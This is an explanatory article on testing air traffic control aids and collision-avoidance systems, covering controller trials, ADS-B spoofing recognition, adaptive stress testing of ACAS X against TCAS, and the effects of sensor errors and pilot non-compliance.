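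Workload scores were about as low in the storm as in the other runs, but some controllers described feeling overwhelmed, and Capiot and colleagues accept that the scores didn't fully capture the difficulty. The runs also aren't strictly comparable, because after the fifth one the team changed the distance at which the tool reported a conflict from ten miles to six, at the controllers' request. The study had no comparison with ordinary sectors. *Feasibility and Benefits of Implementing Flight Centric ATC* (Gil, Vidaller and colleagues, 2023) describes a stronger design, used in Spain. Its 12 controllers worked through seven situations, including a loss of communications and an emergency descent, both with sectors and with flight-centric control. The traffic was the same each time, and the order of the runs was random.

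### False positions on Swedish controllers' screens

False data can be harder to notice than a storm because it can look normal. *Fake Aircraft, Real Threats* (Hagl, Boonsong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether eight experienced Swedish controllers could recognise attacks on ADS-B position broadcasts. The study did not include a decision aid, but controllers are the people who would have to notice that an aid's inputs were wrong.

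Some simulated aircraft sent false heights and speeds, stood still for a few seconds or changed heading without an instruction. Others ignored instructions, sent a false transponder code or had a duplicate with the same identity. After a practice run, the controllers received a short briefing on these six attacks and worked for 25 minutes. They then watched an animated video of how the attacks would look and worked for another 25 minutes.

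Controllers earned 100 points for a correct identification within a minute and fewer for a slower one. They lost 100 points for a wrong answer or for no answer within eight minutes. Hagl and colleagues then adjusted the points for the difficulty of each type of attack and divided the total by the number of attacks. The average score was −391 before the video and −199 after it. Seven of the eight controllers improved, but none scored above zero in either run.

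As Hagl and colleagues describe the scoring formula, a controller who reported nothing could not score below −100. Averages of −391 and −199 therefore suggest that the controllers made several wrong reports per attack, unless the team's calculation differed from its description. In real operations, a wrong report could mean treating a genuine aircraft as fake, and Hagl and colleagues consider that risk too high to leave the decision to an algorithm. Because the score combines missed attacks, wrong labels and false reports, readers can't tell from it how often the controllers detected an attack.

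The controllers rated their awareness of the traffic at 4.2 out of 6 in both runs, despite their poor scores. They were much less confident that they had identified the malicious aircraft, rating their confidence at 1.0 out of 4 before the video and 1.9 after it. Self-rated awareness is therefore a poor measure of how accurately controllers understand the traffic.

It is hard to tell how much the video helped, because everyone had both watched it and had more practice by the final run. A group that repeated the task without the video would have separated its effect from that of practice. The setting may also have made the controllers look worse than they are. They typed instructions instead of speaking by radio, and the simulated airport was Venice. One controller said that the equipment at work lets controllers distinguish a pilot's error from an attack.

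The test was very easy in another respect, because the controllers knew which six attacks to look for and each aircraft had a 30% or 40% chance of being part of one. One participant pointed out that such events almost never happen at work, which makes it hard to stay vigilant. A useful next experiment would be to feed the same false data to a conflict probe. Its alerts might help controllers notice the false positions, or might make those positions more convincing.

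### Graceful degradation

Designers can also try to make failures easier to handle. Edwards and Lee, at NASA, use the term graceful degradation for systems that "tolerate failures by reducing functionality or performance, rather than shutting down completely". For a decision aid, this means the decline has to be slow and visible enough for people to compensate.

A conflict probe that loses its flight plans could, for instance, fall back to assuming that aircraft fly straight. It would then need to shorten its look-ahead time, because straight-line predictions over 20 minutes produce mostly false alerts. It would also need to show the controller that the look-ahead time had changed.

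Edwards and Lee divide the process into four parts: the cause, identifying it, preventing it from affecting the traffic, and recovering if that fails. The retired controllers said that the severity of a problem depended on whether they expected it, how suddenly it came and how long it lasted. Supervisors may start planning 24 hours ahead for a forecast storm, but controllers can only react to one that builds up without warning.

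Edwards and Lee also described indirect effects. A radar failure affects traffic at once, and everyone notices. A storm, by contrast, raises the controller's workload, and the resulting stress and fatigue may later lead to a mistake. Controllers who notice the rising workload can change how they work before anything goes wrong. Edwards and Lee warned that designers and risk assessors can overlook indirect effects because they are less visible, though the damage can be just as severe.

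A gradual fault gives controllers more time to respond than a sudden one only if they notice it. Suppose the delay in position reports grows by two seconds every minute. After seven and a half minutes, the delay is 15 seconds, and an airliner at 480 knots is two nautical miles from where the display shows it. If that is the largest error the controllers can tolerate, and they need four minutes to increase the spacing between aircraft, they have three and a half minutes to discover the fault. An alarm that sounds at a five-second delay leaves them a minute to spare. If the delay jumps suddenly to 15 seconds, they have no time to spare, even with an alarm. Without an alarm, the gradual fault may be harder to spot because nothing on the screen changes abruptly.

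Trials can measure whether controllers recover from a fault in time. Testers record when the fault began, when the controller noticed it and when the traffic was safe again, then compare these times with the moment the safety margin ran out. They can repeat the trial with slow and sudden faults, with and without an alarm.

### Few controllers and too many failures

Qualified controllers are expensive and hard to recruit, so studies often use only five, eight or ten to represent the whole profession. Students are easier to recruit, and *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (2025) tested 204 undergraduates in an air traffic simulation, half with a lower degree of automation and half with a higher one. If each of the 102 people in such a group faces one surprise failure, researchers can estimate the miss rate to within about ten percentage points. But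 students don't have a controller's skills or habits, so they are best for comparing designs. A smaller trial with controllers can then check the most promising design.

The failures in these trials are also far too frequent to be realistic. The go-around model would give a false warning about once in 7,600 approaches, or once in 250 hours for a controller handling 30 arrivals an hour. Beller and colleagues concluded that a study with a realistic mix of landings and go-arounds was not feasible. Participants also know somebody is watching them and probably suspect that something will go wrong.

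Researchers can reduce this problem by using one unannounced failure late in a long session. A controller might work with a reliable aid for 100 minutes before the aid silently misses a conflict. Another group faces the same conflict without an aid, which allows the comparison that Metzger and Parasuraman made. All participants agree beforehand that the session may include undisclosed events, and they learn the details afterwards. The researchers also have to vary the failure, because controllers at the same center talk to each other. This design takes a lot of simulation time, since 40 controllers using the aid provide only 40 useful observations in about 80 hours.

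Even one failure in two hours is hundreds of times more than a good aid should produce, so trials tend to overstate how well controllers catch failures at work. Controllers who miss a failure while half expecting one would probably miss it on a quiet night at work too, but catching one in a trial is weaker evidence that they would catch it at work. Trials with unfamiliar equipment, such as the Swedish study, are an exception, because controllers might do better at their own desks. Air traffic organisations could avoid that problem by adding an unannounced failure to refresher training, where controllers use displays they already know.

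## Collision-avoidance advice: searching for the most likely failures

If a controller misses a conflict, the last protection is onboard equipment that tells the pilots to climb or descend. Large airliners worldwide carry TCAS (Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System), which is conventional software. Its successor, ACAS X (Airborne Collision Avoidance System X), looks up its advice in a precomputed table. A pilot's response over a few seconds is easier to model than a controller handling 20 aircraft, so testers can simulate millions of encounters without human participants. But ACAS X fails so rarely that random simulations reveal little about how it fails. Researchers therefore built another program to search for its failures.

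### Advice calculated in advance

Both systems track nearby aircraft through their transponders. They first give a traffic alert, which prompts the pilots to look for the other aircraft. If the danger grows, they issue a resolution advisory, an instruction such as "climb at 1,500 feet a minute", typically 20 to 40 seconds before a possible collision. The pilots still fly the aircraft, but they are trained to obey at once. The systems on the two aircraft also exchange messages so that they don't send both aircraft in the same direction.

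TCAS projects the two aircraft forward in straight lines and alerts the pilots if they will soon pass too close. Its designers added many hand-written rules to cope with sensor errors and varying pilot responses. Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012), in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, explain how ACAS X replaces these rules. Its designers supply a model of how likely the aircraft are to move in various ways after each possible instruction. They also set costs, with a very high one for a near mid-air collision and small ones for alerting the pilots or reversing an earlier instruction. A computer then works backwards from the moment of possible collision, using

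$$V_t(s) = \min_a \Big[\, c(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,V_{t+1}(s') \Big]$$

Here $V_t(s)$ is the lowest expected cost from situation $s$ at time $t$, $c(s,a)$ is the immediate cost of advice $a$, and $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the chance that this advice leads to situation $s'$ at the next step.

In an invented example, a near mid-air collision carries a penalty of 1,000 points and an alert carries a penalty of 1. One step before a possible collision, giving no alert leaves a 2% chance of a near mid-air collision, for an expected penalty of 20. A "climb" alert adds 1 point but cuts the chance to 0.1%, for an expected total of 2, so the table stores "climb". One step earlier, the aircraft have only a 10% chance of reaching that situation, and otherwise they pass harmlessly. Waiting therefore has an expected penalty of 0.2, while alerting has a penalty of at least 1, so the best choice at that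 point is not to alert.

Kochenderfer and colleagues found the same pattern in a simplified version of the real table. When two level aircraft are at nearly the same height, it can be best to wait and see which one ends up higher. This surprised many people who had worked on TCAS for years. Waiting avoids needless alerts but leaves less time to react if the aircraft then do something unexpected.

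The real problem may need as many as 10 million situations. The 2012 calculation took about ten minutes on a desktop computer and produced a table of about 300 megabytes. In flight, the system estimates the positions and speeds of the aircraft once a second and looks up the best advice in that table.

The ACAS X table comes from optimising against a model and doesn't change in flight, although MGHPCC's *ACAS X*, a page from a Massachusetts computing centre, describes this as machine learning. As with systems that learn from data, anything missing from the model can lead to poor advice. The 2012 model left out approaches to closely spaced parallel runways, where aircraft routinely fly side by side. In simulations of those approaches, ACAS X issued 2,783 more advisories than TCAS, an increase of over a third.

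### Encounter models and the risk ratio

MIT Lincoln Laboratory helped to develop both systems. To test them, it fitted an encounter model to a large body of US radar data. One part of the model generates realistic geometry for two aircraft at their closest point. Another generates the pilots' turns, climbs and changes of speed second by second.

Testers run the same encounters with and without the collision avoidance system and calculate the risk ratio:

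$$\text{risk ratio} = \frac{P(\text{near mid-air collision with the system})}{P(\text{near mid-air collision without it})}$$

If 1,000 simulated encounters end in a near mid-air collision without the system and 48 do with it, the risk ratio is 0.048. The system's advice may have caused some of those 48, in encounters that would otherwise have ended safely.

Kochenderfer and colleagues reported risk ratios for an early prototype. Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues, in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*, gave newer ones in 2015 for encounters in which both aircraft carried the system. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, quote later FAA figures from three sets of encounters:

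| Test | Measure | TCAS | ACAS X | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Risk ratio | 0.0896 | 0.0480 | 46% |
| 2015, 1.5 million encounters | Risk ratio | 0.0080 | 0.0028 | 65% |
| 2018, 6 million encounters | Near mid-air collisions per 10,000 encounters | 2.2 | 1.7 | 20% |
| 2018, 75 million encounters | Near mid-air collisions per 10,000 encounters | 4.4 | 3.6 | 17% |
| 2018, 100,000 more dangerous encounters | Near mid-air collisions per 10,000 encounters | 411 | 187 | 54% |

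ACAS X did better than TCAS in every test. In another set of encounters, it also alerted aircraft about half as often, so the extra safety did not come from more alerts. The size of the benefit is much less certain. The three 2018 tests used the same version of ACAS X, but the reduction ranged from 17% to 54% depending on the encounters.

The standards body RTCA accepted ACAS X as the next standard in September 2018. In February 2026, the US accident investigator, NTSB (2026), recommended that the FAA require ACAS X on new aircraft that must carry TCAS, and that existing aircraft switch to it.

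Random sampling works well for estimating a risk ratio, but it is a slow way to study failures. In the set of six million encounters, about one in 5,700 ended in a near mid-air collision with ACAS X in use. Many encounters are far safer than this average. If one of them ends in a near mid-air collision once in a million runs, 2,000 random runs of it have only a 0.2% chance of including that failure.

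### Adaptive stress testing

A simulator normally draws the pilots' manoeuvres at random from the encounter model. In adaptive stress testing, a second program, which learns by trial and error, chooses them instead. It runs the same encounter thousands of times and receives a score after each run. Lee and colleagues define the reward at each step as

$$R_t = \begin{cases} \log p(x_t \mid s_t) & \text{while the run continues} \\ R_E & \text{if it ends in a near mid-air collision} \\ -d & \text{if it ends without one} \end{cases}$$

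Here $x_t$ is the disturbance the program chooses at time $t$, in this case the pilots' actions. The term $p(x_t \mid s_t)$ is the likelihood of that disturbance in situation $s_t$ under the encounter model, $R_E$ is a fixed bonus, and $d$ is the smallest distance between the aircraft. The program tries to maximise the sum of these rewards. Adding logarithms amounts to multiplying probabilities, so among the paths that end in failure, the most likely one gets the highest score.

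Without the probability term, the search would produce failures that no system could prevent. Lee and colleagues give the example of an oncoming car that swerves into your lane at the last moment. A simulated pilot can similarly turn into another aircraft's path.

A three-step example with invented figures shows how the scoring works. The bonus is 100, and distances are in feet:

| What one pilot does | Probability of each step | Whole path | Sum of logs | Outcome | Score |
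|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turns gently towards the other aircraft, keeps turning, starts a slow descent | 0.2, 0.5, 0.1 | 1 in 100 | −4.6 | Near mid-air collision, 400 feet apart | 95.4 |
| Flies level twice, then dives at the other aircraft | 0.7, 0.9, 0.0001 | 1 in 16,000 | −9.7 | Near mid-air collision, 20 feet apart | 90.3 |
| Flies level throughout | 0.7, 0.9, 0.9 | 57% | −0.6 | Safe, 2,000 feet apart | −2,000.6 |

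The gentle turn scores higher than the dive because it is about 160 times as likely and both count equally as failures. Once a path counts as a failure, bringing the aircraft even closer does not raise its score. Level flight is the most likely path of all but scores worst because the aircraft pass safely.

The distance penalty helps the search find its first failure. The original formula gave every safe run a score of minus infinity, so a pass at 600 feet scored the same as one at six miles. With the penalty, the program can work towards a failure through closer and closer passes.

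### A search that controls only the random seeds

The FAA gave the testers ACAS X as a compiled program. They could run it forward second by second but could not read its memory or return it to an earlier moment. This is a problem for tree search, a technique best known from game-playing programs, because it has to go back to earlier positions and try different moves.

Lee and colleagues avoided this problem by controlling only the simulator's random seeds. A seed is a number, or a short list of numbers, that starts a random number generator, and the same seed always produces the same manoeuvre. To return to the 20th second of a promising run, the program restarts the simulation and feeds in the same seeds.

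The search builds a tree with one level for each second of the encounter. At each point it either tries a new seed or reuses an old one. After $N$ visits to a point, it allows only about $0.5N^{0.85}$ different seeds there. That is about 25 seeds after 100 visits, so it has to revisit old choices often enough to judge them. Among the old seeds, it picks the one with the highest value of

$$Q + 100\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{n}}$$

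where $Q$ is the average score from that point onwards in earlier runs with this seed, and $n$ is the number of those runs. The square root gives a boost to seeds that the search has rarely tried. When a run leaves the known part of the tree, the program picks seeds at random until the run ends. It then updates the averages along the path. It also stores the best run so far as a list of seeds, which the developers can replay to see exactly what happened.

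The search doesn't depend on how the tested system works inside, so it could also test a neural network, provided that every random choice comes from the seed. If a learned system gave different answers to the same input for reasons the tester can't control, the tester couldn't reliably replay a run.

### Failures in two-aircraft encounters

Lee and colleagues searched 100 encounters between two aircraft that both carried a prototype of ACAS X. Each search used 2,000 runs of up to 50 seconds. The simulated sensors were perfect, and the pilots always obeyed instructions, responding five seconds after the first and three seconds after any later one. The search controlled how the pilots flew before they responded and how they turned and changed speed afterwards.

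The search found a near mid-air collision in 18 of the 100 encounters. In each of those 18, the system failed under at least one set of manoeuvres, however unlikely those manoeuvres were. Like other stress-test results, this is not a failure rate.

In several of the failures, the aircraft crossed in altitude while a pilot was still reacting. In one case, ACAS X issued a climb advisory to a pilot. During the pilot's five-second response delay, that aircraft dropped below the other one, so the climb took it back towards the other aircraft. ACAS X reversed the advisory, but the pilot needed another three seconds to respond, and the near mid-air collision occurred 36 seconds into the encounter.

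Some failures involved a pilot who first manoeuvred hard in the opposite direction to the advice, then obeyed it. Others involved very fast turns, or an aircraft that suddenly climbed or dived towards another just as they were about to pass. Most of the failures had several causes. In the crossing example, the aircraft were also turning towards each other, which left less time to avoid a collision.

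Lee and colleagues give the crossing example a probability density of $5.3 \times 10^{-18}$, which is useful only for ranking paths against each other. It isn't the probability of the event, because manoeuvres vary continuously and any exact path therefore has a probability of zero.

Even the ranking depends on the encounter model. In real life, a traffic alert would usually come before the sudden dives that the search found, and pilots who know about a nearby aircraft are less likely to dive at it. The simulator did not include that effect, so Lee and colleagues conclude that such failures are even rarer than their model predicts. If real pilots in the three-step example started the slow descent once in 2,000 times instead of once in ten, the gentle path would be less likely than the dive, and the search would have put the wrong failure first.

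Testers cannot fully answer this objection, but they can reduce the problem. They can recalculate the likelihood of each failure under other plausible pilot models and see whether it still ranks highly. They can also ask experts whether pilots fly the way the simulated pilots do in these failures. An unrealistic failure wastes some of the developers' time, which is much less serious than the search missing a realistic failure because the pilot model assigns it too low a likelihood.

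### When the search finds nothing

The search found no failures in the other 82 encounters. Lee and colleagues say that either no failure was possible from those starting positions or the search missed it. The number of failures grew as they allowed more computing time, so a longer search would probably have found more. Random sampling found none in the same computing time. Finding no failures with the tree search is therefore better evidence of safety than finding none with random sampling, but it is still weak evidence.

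Formal verification, which researchers have applied to ACAS X, can prove that a failure is impossible within a mathematical model. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues note in *Differential Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* that these studies had to concentrate on core components and generally used simpler models of aircraft and pilots. Search complements proof because it can use a more detailed model, although it covers only a few cases rather than all of them.

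Testers can also check whether a search works by running it on a system with a known fault. Lee and colleagues did this by accident when they moved on to encounters between three aircraft. They placed the aircraft on a circle, all heading for the centre and due to meet after about 40 seconds. The search used 1,000 runs for each of 100 encounters and found near mid-air collisions in 25 of them.

Some of these failures came from the way the aircraft coordinate. ACAS X works in pairs, with one aircraft sending the other an instruction not to climb or not to descend. When three aircraft meet, one can receive both instructions. That aircraft normally stays level while the others pass above and below it. In the failures, all three received contradictory instructions and were then told to follow the same vertical rate, so they converged without gaining any vertical separation. When Lee and colleagues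 reported this, the ACAS X developers already knew about the problem and were working on it. The search found this design flaw without being directed to it, which is the best evidence in the study that the method works.

A search can't reveal failures in situations that its starting points leave out. In January 2025, an airliner with TCAS collided with an Army helicopter near Washington. The airliner's pilots received a traffic alert about 20 seconds before the collision but no instruction to climb or descend, because TCAS withholds these instructions from descending aircraft below 900 feet to avoid nuisance alerts. *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Wagner, 2026) reports that ACAS X gave the traffic alert eight seconds earlier in a simulation of the accident. But ACAS X has the same height limit. When the investigators lowered the limit to 300 feet in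 simulation, the risk of a near mid-air collision fell by more than 90%. A search would have to start from encounters near the ground to expose this weakness.

### Where ACAS X fails and TCAS succeeds

An airline or regulator replacing TCAS also needs to know whether the new system is worse at anything. Differential adaptive stress testing looks for encounters in which ACAS X fails and TCAS does not. It runs two copies of the simulator with the same seeds, one for each system. The score is

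$$G = F_{\text{ACAS X}} - F_{\text{TCAS}} + \sum_t \left(\log p_t^{\text{ACAS X}} + \log p_t^{\text{TCAS}}\right)$$

where $F$ is the bonus $R_E$ if that system's run ends in a near mid-air collision, and minus the closest distance if it doesn't. If the two systems give the same advice, the aircraft fly the same paths and the first two terms cancel. The search can gain from them only where the advice differs.

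Lee and colleagues searched 2,700 encounters with a later prototype, using 3,000 runs for each, and kept the ten best paths from every encounter. They then swapped the systems to look for cases where TCAS fails and ACAS X succeeds:

| Only this system fails | Paths kept | Paths with a near mid-air collision | Encounters they came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS X | 27,000 | 28 | 10 |
| TCAS | 27,000 | 39 | 22 |

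Many of the ACAS X failures involved an aircraft that was turning while climbing or descending very fast. In one, an aircraft climbed at over 4,800 feet a minute as it turned towards another. ACAS X advised it to level off, but too late. In the same encounter, TCAS alerted both aircraft earlier and kept them apart. The designers of ACAS X had good reason to accept some delay before an alert, because over half of US TCAS advisories in one four-year period involved aircraft that were flying safely 500 feet apart in height. The search showed them the encounters in which that delay led to failure.

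TCAS tended to fail by reversing its instructions at the wrong moment. In one case, two aircraft approached almost head-on at the same height, and TCAS gave its first instructions just as they crossed in height. Obeying these instructions brought the aircraft closer together. TCAS then reversed the instructions, but the aircraft crossed again before the pilots responded, and then a third time. ACAS X gave its instructions slightly earlier and did not reverse them.

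Lee and colleagues find it reassuring that the search found 39% more failures for TCAS, in line with random sampling. That is weak support, because several of the ten best paths from one encounter may be variations on the same failure. Comparing the counts of 22 and 10 encounters is fairer. If the two systems were equally prone to such failures, a split at least that uneven would arise by chance about one time in 20. The risk ratios are much better evidence that ACAS X is safer overall. The differential search is useful for the examples it finds, and Lee and colleagues say their results contributed to the certification case for ACAS X.

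The same technique also suits regression testing, where it can search for situations in which only the new version of a system fails. This may be most valuable for learned systems, because retraining can change their behaviour in almost any situation.

### Small drones and driverless cars

ACAS sXu is a version for small drones that fly out of their operators' sight. Lipkis, Lee and colleagues tested a prototype in simulation in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Collision Avoidance Systems for Small UASs*. They defined failure as a near mid-air collision, meaning an approach within 50 feet horizontally and 15 feet vertically. This volume is nearly 700 times smaller than the one used for airliners, so random sampling is less likely to find failures.

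Lipkis and colleagues replaced the tree search with deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns which disturbances to choose. This method performed significantly better than the tree search. They also explain that random tests for such rare events often need an expert to aim them at likely weaknesses. Independent testers want a search that needs little of this guidance, because their job is to find problems that nobody expected.

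*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) applies the method to a simulated driverless car with noisy sensors as it nears a pedestrian crossing. There too, the researchers tried deep reinforcement learning as an alternative to tree search.

### From one likely failure to many

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three tasks: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. Success at one doesn't guarantee success at the others.

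Suppose the most likely failure is a sudden dive with a probability of one in a million, while 1,000 slightly different failures that begin with a gentle turn each have a probability of one in ten million. Adaptive stress testing would rank the dive first. But the gentle-turn failures have a combined probability of one in 10,000 and account for 99% of all failures, so fixing only the dive would hardly reduce the risk.

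Newer methods therefore try to collect many failures in the proportions in which they would occur. For a path that ends in failure, the target is

$$P(\text{path} \mid \text{failure}) = \frac{P(\text{path})}{P(\text{failure})}$$

A standard way to do this is to start from a known failure path and change it slightly. If the new path is safe, the program discards it. If it also fails and is at least as likely as the old one, the program moves to it. If it fails but is only half as likely, the program moves to it half the time. After enough steps, the program has visited failures in proportion to their likelihood, without having to compute $P(\text{failure})$. In the example, about 99 in 100 of the visited paths would begin with a gentle turn.

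However, such a program can get stuck on one kind of failure. Every path between a gentle turn and a dive may be safe, in which case small changes will never lead from one kind to the other. Testers can reduce this problem by starting from several different failures, which adaptive stress testing is good at finding.

A Stanford thesis, *Algorithms for black-box safety validation*, instead approximates the distribution of failures with a sampling method that accounts for the current situation when choosing the next disturbance. It also generates descriptions of failures in a formal language that can express timing. These descriptions could help sort individual failures into types, which Lee and colleagues did by hand.

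Delecki and colleagues train a diffusion model, the kind of model behind many image generators, to turn random noise into sequences of disturbances that make a system fail. Their work appears on *Risk quantification for insurance of physical AI*, a page by Valgo, a company that turns simulation results into loss estimates for insurers. Autonomous systems have no claims history, so an insurer needs to know the whole range of likely failures, and a single worst example is of little use.

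*Algorithms for Validation*, a 2026 textbook by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, brings these methods into one framework. It covers searching for failures, estimating their probability, calculating which situations a system could reach, explaining failures, and monitoring systems in use. A talk at JuliaCon 2025, a programming conference, applied some of the book's algorithms to two aircraft on a collision course, where observation errors mislead the software meant to keep them apart.

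A representative collection of failures doesn't give the failure rate. Testers can estimate the rate with importance sampling, which makes failures more common in the simulation and then corrects the estimate for the increase. The collection and the estimate depend on the disturbance model as much as the original search does. The ACAS X searches varied only the pilots' manoeuvres, so even a perfect sample of failures from that simulator would include none caused by a wrong altitude reading or by a pilot who ignored the advice.

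## Collision avoidance with faulty sensors and real pilots

Real altimeters are slightly wrong, and pilots sometimes respond late or not at all. *What Matters in the Effectiveness of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (Stroeve, 2023) included both problems in a comparison of TCAS with ACAS Xa, the version of ACAS X for airliners. The estimated risk rose for both systems, and ACAS Xa lost its advantage over TCAS in the most complicated encounters.

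### One simulation for aircraft, sensors and pilots

Stroeve, of the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre (NLR), used an agent-based model, which represents each aircraft, sensor, avoidance system and pilot as a separate part that reacts to the others. About once a second, the sensors measure the aircraft's positions, with some error. The avoidance software turns these measurements into advice, the pilots respond in some way, and the aircraft move, which changes the next measurements.

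The test used four sets of 50,000 encounters each, all of which would end in a near mid-air collision if nobody acted. The aircraft flew straight in the first set, turned in the second, changed their rate of climb or descent in the third, and did both in the fourth. The aircraft met at about 12,000 feet. Stroeve ran each encounter once without random errors and 20 times with them, which makes a million runs with errors per set. The sets don't reflect how often each kind of encounter happens in real traffic, where straight paths are far more common.

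The sizes of the sensor errors came mostly from equipment standards. Each altimeter had a constant error, typically about 54 feet, and a fluctuating one of about 5 feet. The measured distance to the other aircraft had a constant error of about 125 feet and a fluctuating one of 50 feet, and the measured direction was typically off by 12 to 18 degrees.

The standard pilot model obeys every instruction, responding to the first after 5 seconds and to later ones after 2.5 seconds. Stroeve compared it with simulated pilots whose delays and control movements varied, and with others who also ignored 10% of first instructions. Some of the pilots who ignored a first instruction reconsidered when the instruction changed, and those who never did were called "stubborn".

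### Simulating sensor errors

A simulated altimeter reading can combine several errors:

$$z_t = h_{t-d} + b + e_t, \qquad e_t = \rho\,e_{t-1} + w_t$$

Here $z_t$ is the reading at time $t$, $h$ is the true altitude, $d$ is a delay, $b$ is a constant bias and $e_t$ is noise. A share $\rho$ of the previous noise carries over to the next reading (88% in the NLR altimeter model), and $w_t$ is a new random error.

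| Error | How testers simulate it |
|---|---|
| Random noise | Draw a new $w_t$ for every reading |
| Constant bias | Draw $b$ once and keep it for the whole run |
| Delay | Supply the reading from $d$ seconds earlier |
| Dropout | Delete readings, singly or in long gaps |
| False target | Add the track of an aircraft that doesn't exist |
| Shared error | Apply the same error to several sensors |

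The average size of an error is a poor predictor of its effect. Software can usually fill the gaps when a sensor loses 5% of its readings one at a time, but if the same 5% is lost in 20-second gaps, one gap may cover most of the time available to avoid a collision. When a sensor reports a false target, testers also need to check whether avoiding it sends the real aircraft towards other traffic.

Errors shared by sensors can help or harm. If the altimeters on two aircraft both read 100 feet too high, the measured height difference between the aircraft is still right. But if software checks one sensor against another and both have the same error, the check won't detect it.

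Constant bias is usually worse than noise of the same size, because software can average away noise but not bias. In an invented example, an aircraft is 120 feet below another that stays level. Simple avoidance software averages 16 altitude readings and tells the lower aircraft to move away from the other, so the correct advice is to descend. Descending at 1,500 feet a minute for the last eight seconds takes the aircraft down 200 feet, and it passes 320 feet below the other.

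Now suppose its altimeter always reads 150 feet too high. The average is also 150 feet too high, so the software calculates that the aircraft is 30 feet above the other and tells it to climb. It climbs 200 feet and passes 80 feet above the other, close enough to count as a near mid-air collision.

With random noise of 150 feet instead, the errors mostly cancel. The typical error of the average is

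$$\frac{150}{\sqrt{16}} = 37.5 \text{ feet}$$

The software gives the wrong advice only if the average is more than 120 feet too high. This happens about once in 1,500 times if each reading's error is independent of the last. If 88% of each error carries over to the next reading, the typical error of the average is 113 feet and the advice is wrong about one time in seven. Testers therefore need to measure how quickly errors change as well as how large they are.

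### Why conventional estimates are too low

Validation studies have usually added altimeter errors after the simulation. Testers run each encounter once with perfect sensors and record the vertical distance $d$ at which the aircraft pass. They then calculate the chance that altimeter errors would have brought the aircraft within 100 feet:

$$P = \Phi\!\left(\frac{100-d}{\sigma}\right) - \Phi\!\left(\frac{-100-d}{\sigma}\right)$$

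Here $\sigma$ is the combined error of the two altimeters, about 76 feet in the NLR model. If the aircraft pass 250 feet apart in the simulation, the formula gives a 2.4% chance of a near mid-air collision.

The formula assumes that an altimeter error changes the distance between the aircraft but not the advice. Stroeve's *Stochastic Dynamic Agent-based Modelling for Evaluation of ACAS and DAA Systems* gives a counterexample in which two descending aircraft both have ACAS Xa, but only one pilot follows its advice. With perfect sensors, the software advises this pilot to keep descending, then five seconds later to climb. The aircraft pass 1,376 feet apart, so the formula gives practically no chance of a near mid-air collision. But in one run with ordinary sensor errors, the software advises the pilot to descend faster, and a near mid-air collision follows.

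Simulating the altimeter bias during the encounter gave higher estimates of near mid-air collisions in all three sets with turns or vertical changes. In the set with only vertical changes, the estimate rose from 132 to 159 per 100,000 encounters for ACAS Xa (20%) and from 163 to 176 for TCAS (8%). Straight encounters produced almost no near mid-air collisions with either method.

The largest increase was 63%, for ACAS Xa in encounters with turns only. That figure is less reliable because it depends on 66 near mid-air collisions in a million runs. Each encounter ran 20 times, so those 66 may come from only a few encounters.

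Stroeve suggests that the increases are larger for ACAS Xa because its developers tuned it with simulations that handled altimeter errors the conventional way. This is plausible but untested. If it is right, testing ACAS Xa in the simulator used to tune it won't reveal that simulator's mistakes, which is also a problem for Project Bluebird's Mallard agent. Stroeve therefore wants approval tests to use different models of sensors and pilots, as well as different encounters.

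### Pilots matter more than the choice of system

These are Stroeve's results for the hardest set, in which aircraft both turn and change their vertical speed:

| Simulated conditions | TCAS, per 100,000 encounters | ACAS Xa, per 100,000 encounters |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect sensors, standard pilots | 314 | 196 |
| Sensor errors, standard pilots | 393 | 343 |
| Sensor errors, varied delays and control movements | 463 | 489 |
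| Same, but pilots ignore some instructions and may reconsider | 761 | 947 |
| Same, but pilots who ignore the first instruction never reconsider | 1,950 | 2,110 |

With perfect sensors and standard pilots, ACAS Xa has 38% fewer near mid-air collisions than TCAS. With sensor errors, its advantage falls to 13%, and once the pilots vary, it does slightly worse. The difference between the systems is small compared with the effect of pilots ignoring instructions.

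A simple formula shows where the risk from stubborn pilots comes from:

$$P = (1-q)^2 P_{\text{both}} + 2q(1-q)\,P_{\text{one}} + q^2$$

Here $q$ is the chance that a crew ignores the advice, $P_{\text{both}}$ is the risk when both crews obey, and $P_{\text{one}}$ is the risk when only one does. The last term is the chance that neither obeys; in these encounters, a near mid-air collision always follows when that happens. For TCAS, $P_{\text{both}}$ is 0.39% and $P_{\text{one}}$ is 3.3%. With $q$ at 10%, the three terms are 0.3%, 0.6% and 1%, which add up to almost exactly the simulated risk. Over half of the risk therefore comes from encounters where both crews ignore the advice, which conventional validation studies left out.

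The size of the pilot effect depends heavily on the assumed 10%. European radar data support that figure for first instructions in general, but pilots failed to follow 27% of instructions to climb or descend. Near 20 large US airports, the figure was 38%. In a survey, pilots' most common reason for not following an instruction was that they could see the other aircraft, so these rates may be too high for truly dangerous encounters.

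Stroeve tested a development version of ACAS Xa at one altitude, without some of the position data it can use, and drew no final conclusion about which system is better, so the results don't show that airlines should keep TCAS. In straight encounters where one crew ignored the advice, ACAS Xa had less than half as many near mid-air collisions as TCAS. A 2022 European validation study using encounters modelled on real traffic found ACAS Xa 16% to 24% safer than TCAS when pilots obeyed and 47% safer when one did not.

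### Remotely piloted aircraft that can't get past each other

ACAS Xu is a version of ACAS X for remotely piloted aircraft. It gives last-moment instructions and also shows the pilot, up to a few minutes ahead, which headings and rates of climb to avoid. It doesn't coordinate this early guidance between the two aircraft or tell pilots how to return to their route without causing a new conflict.

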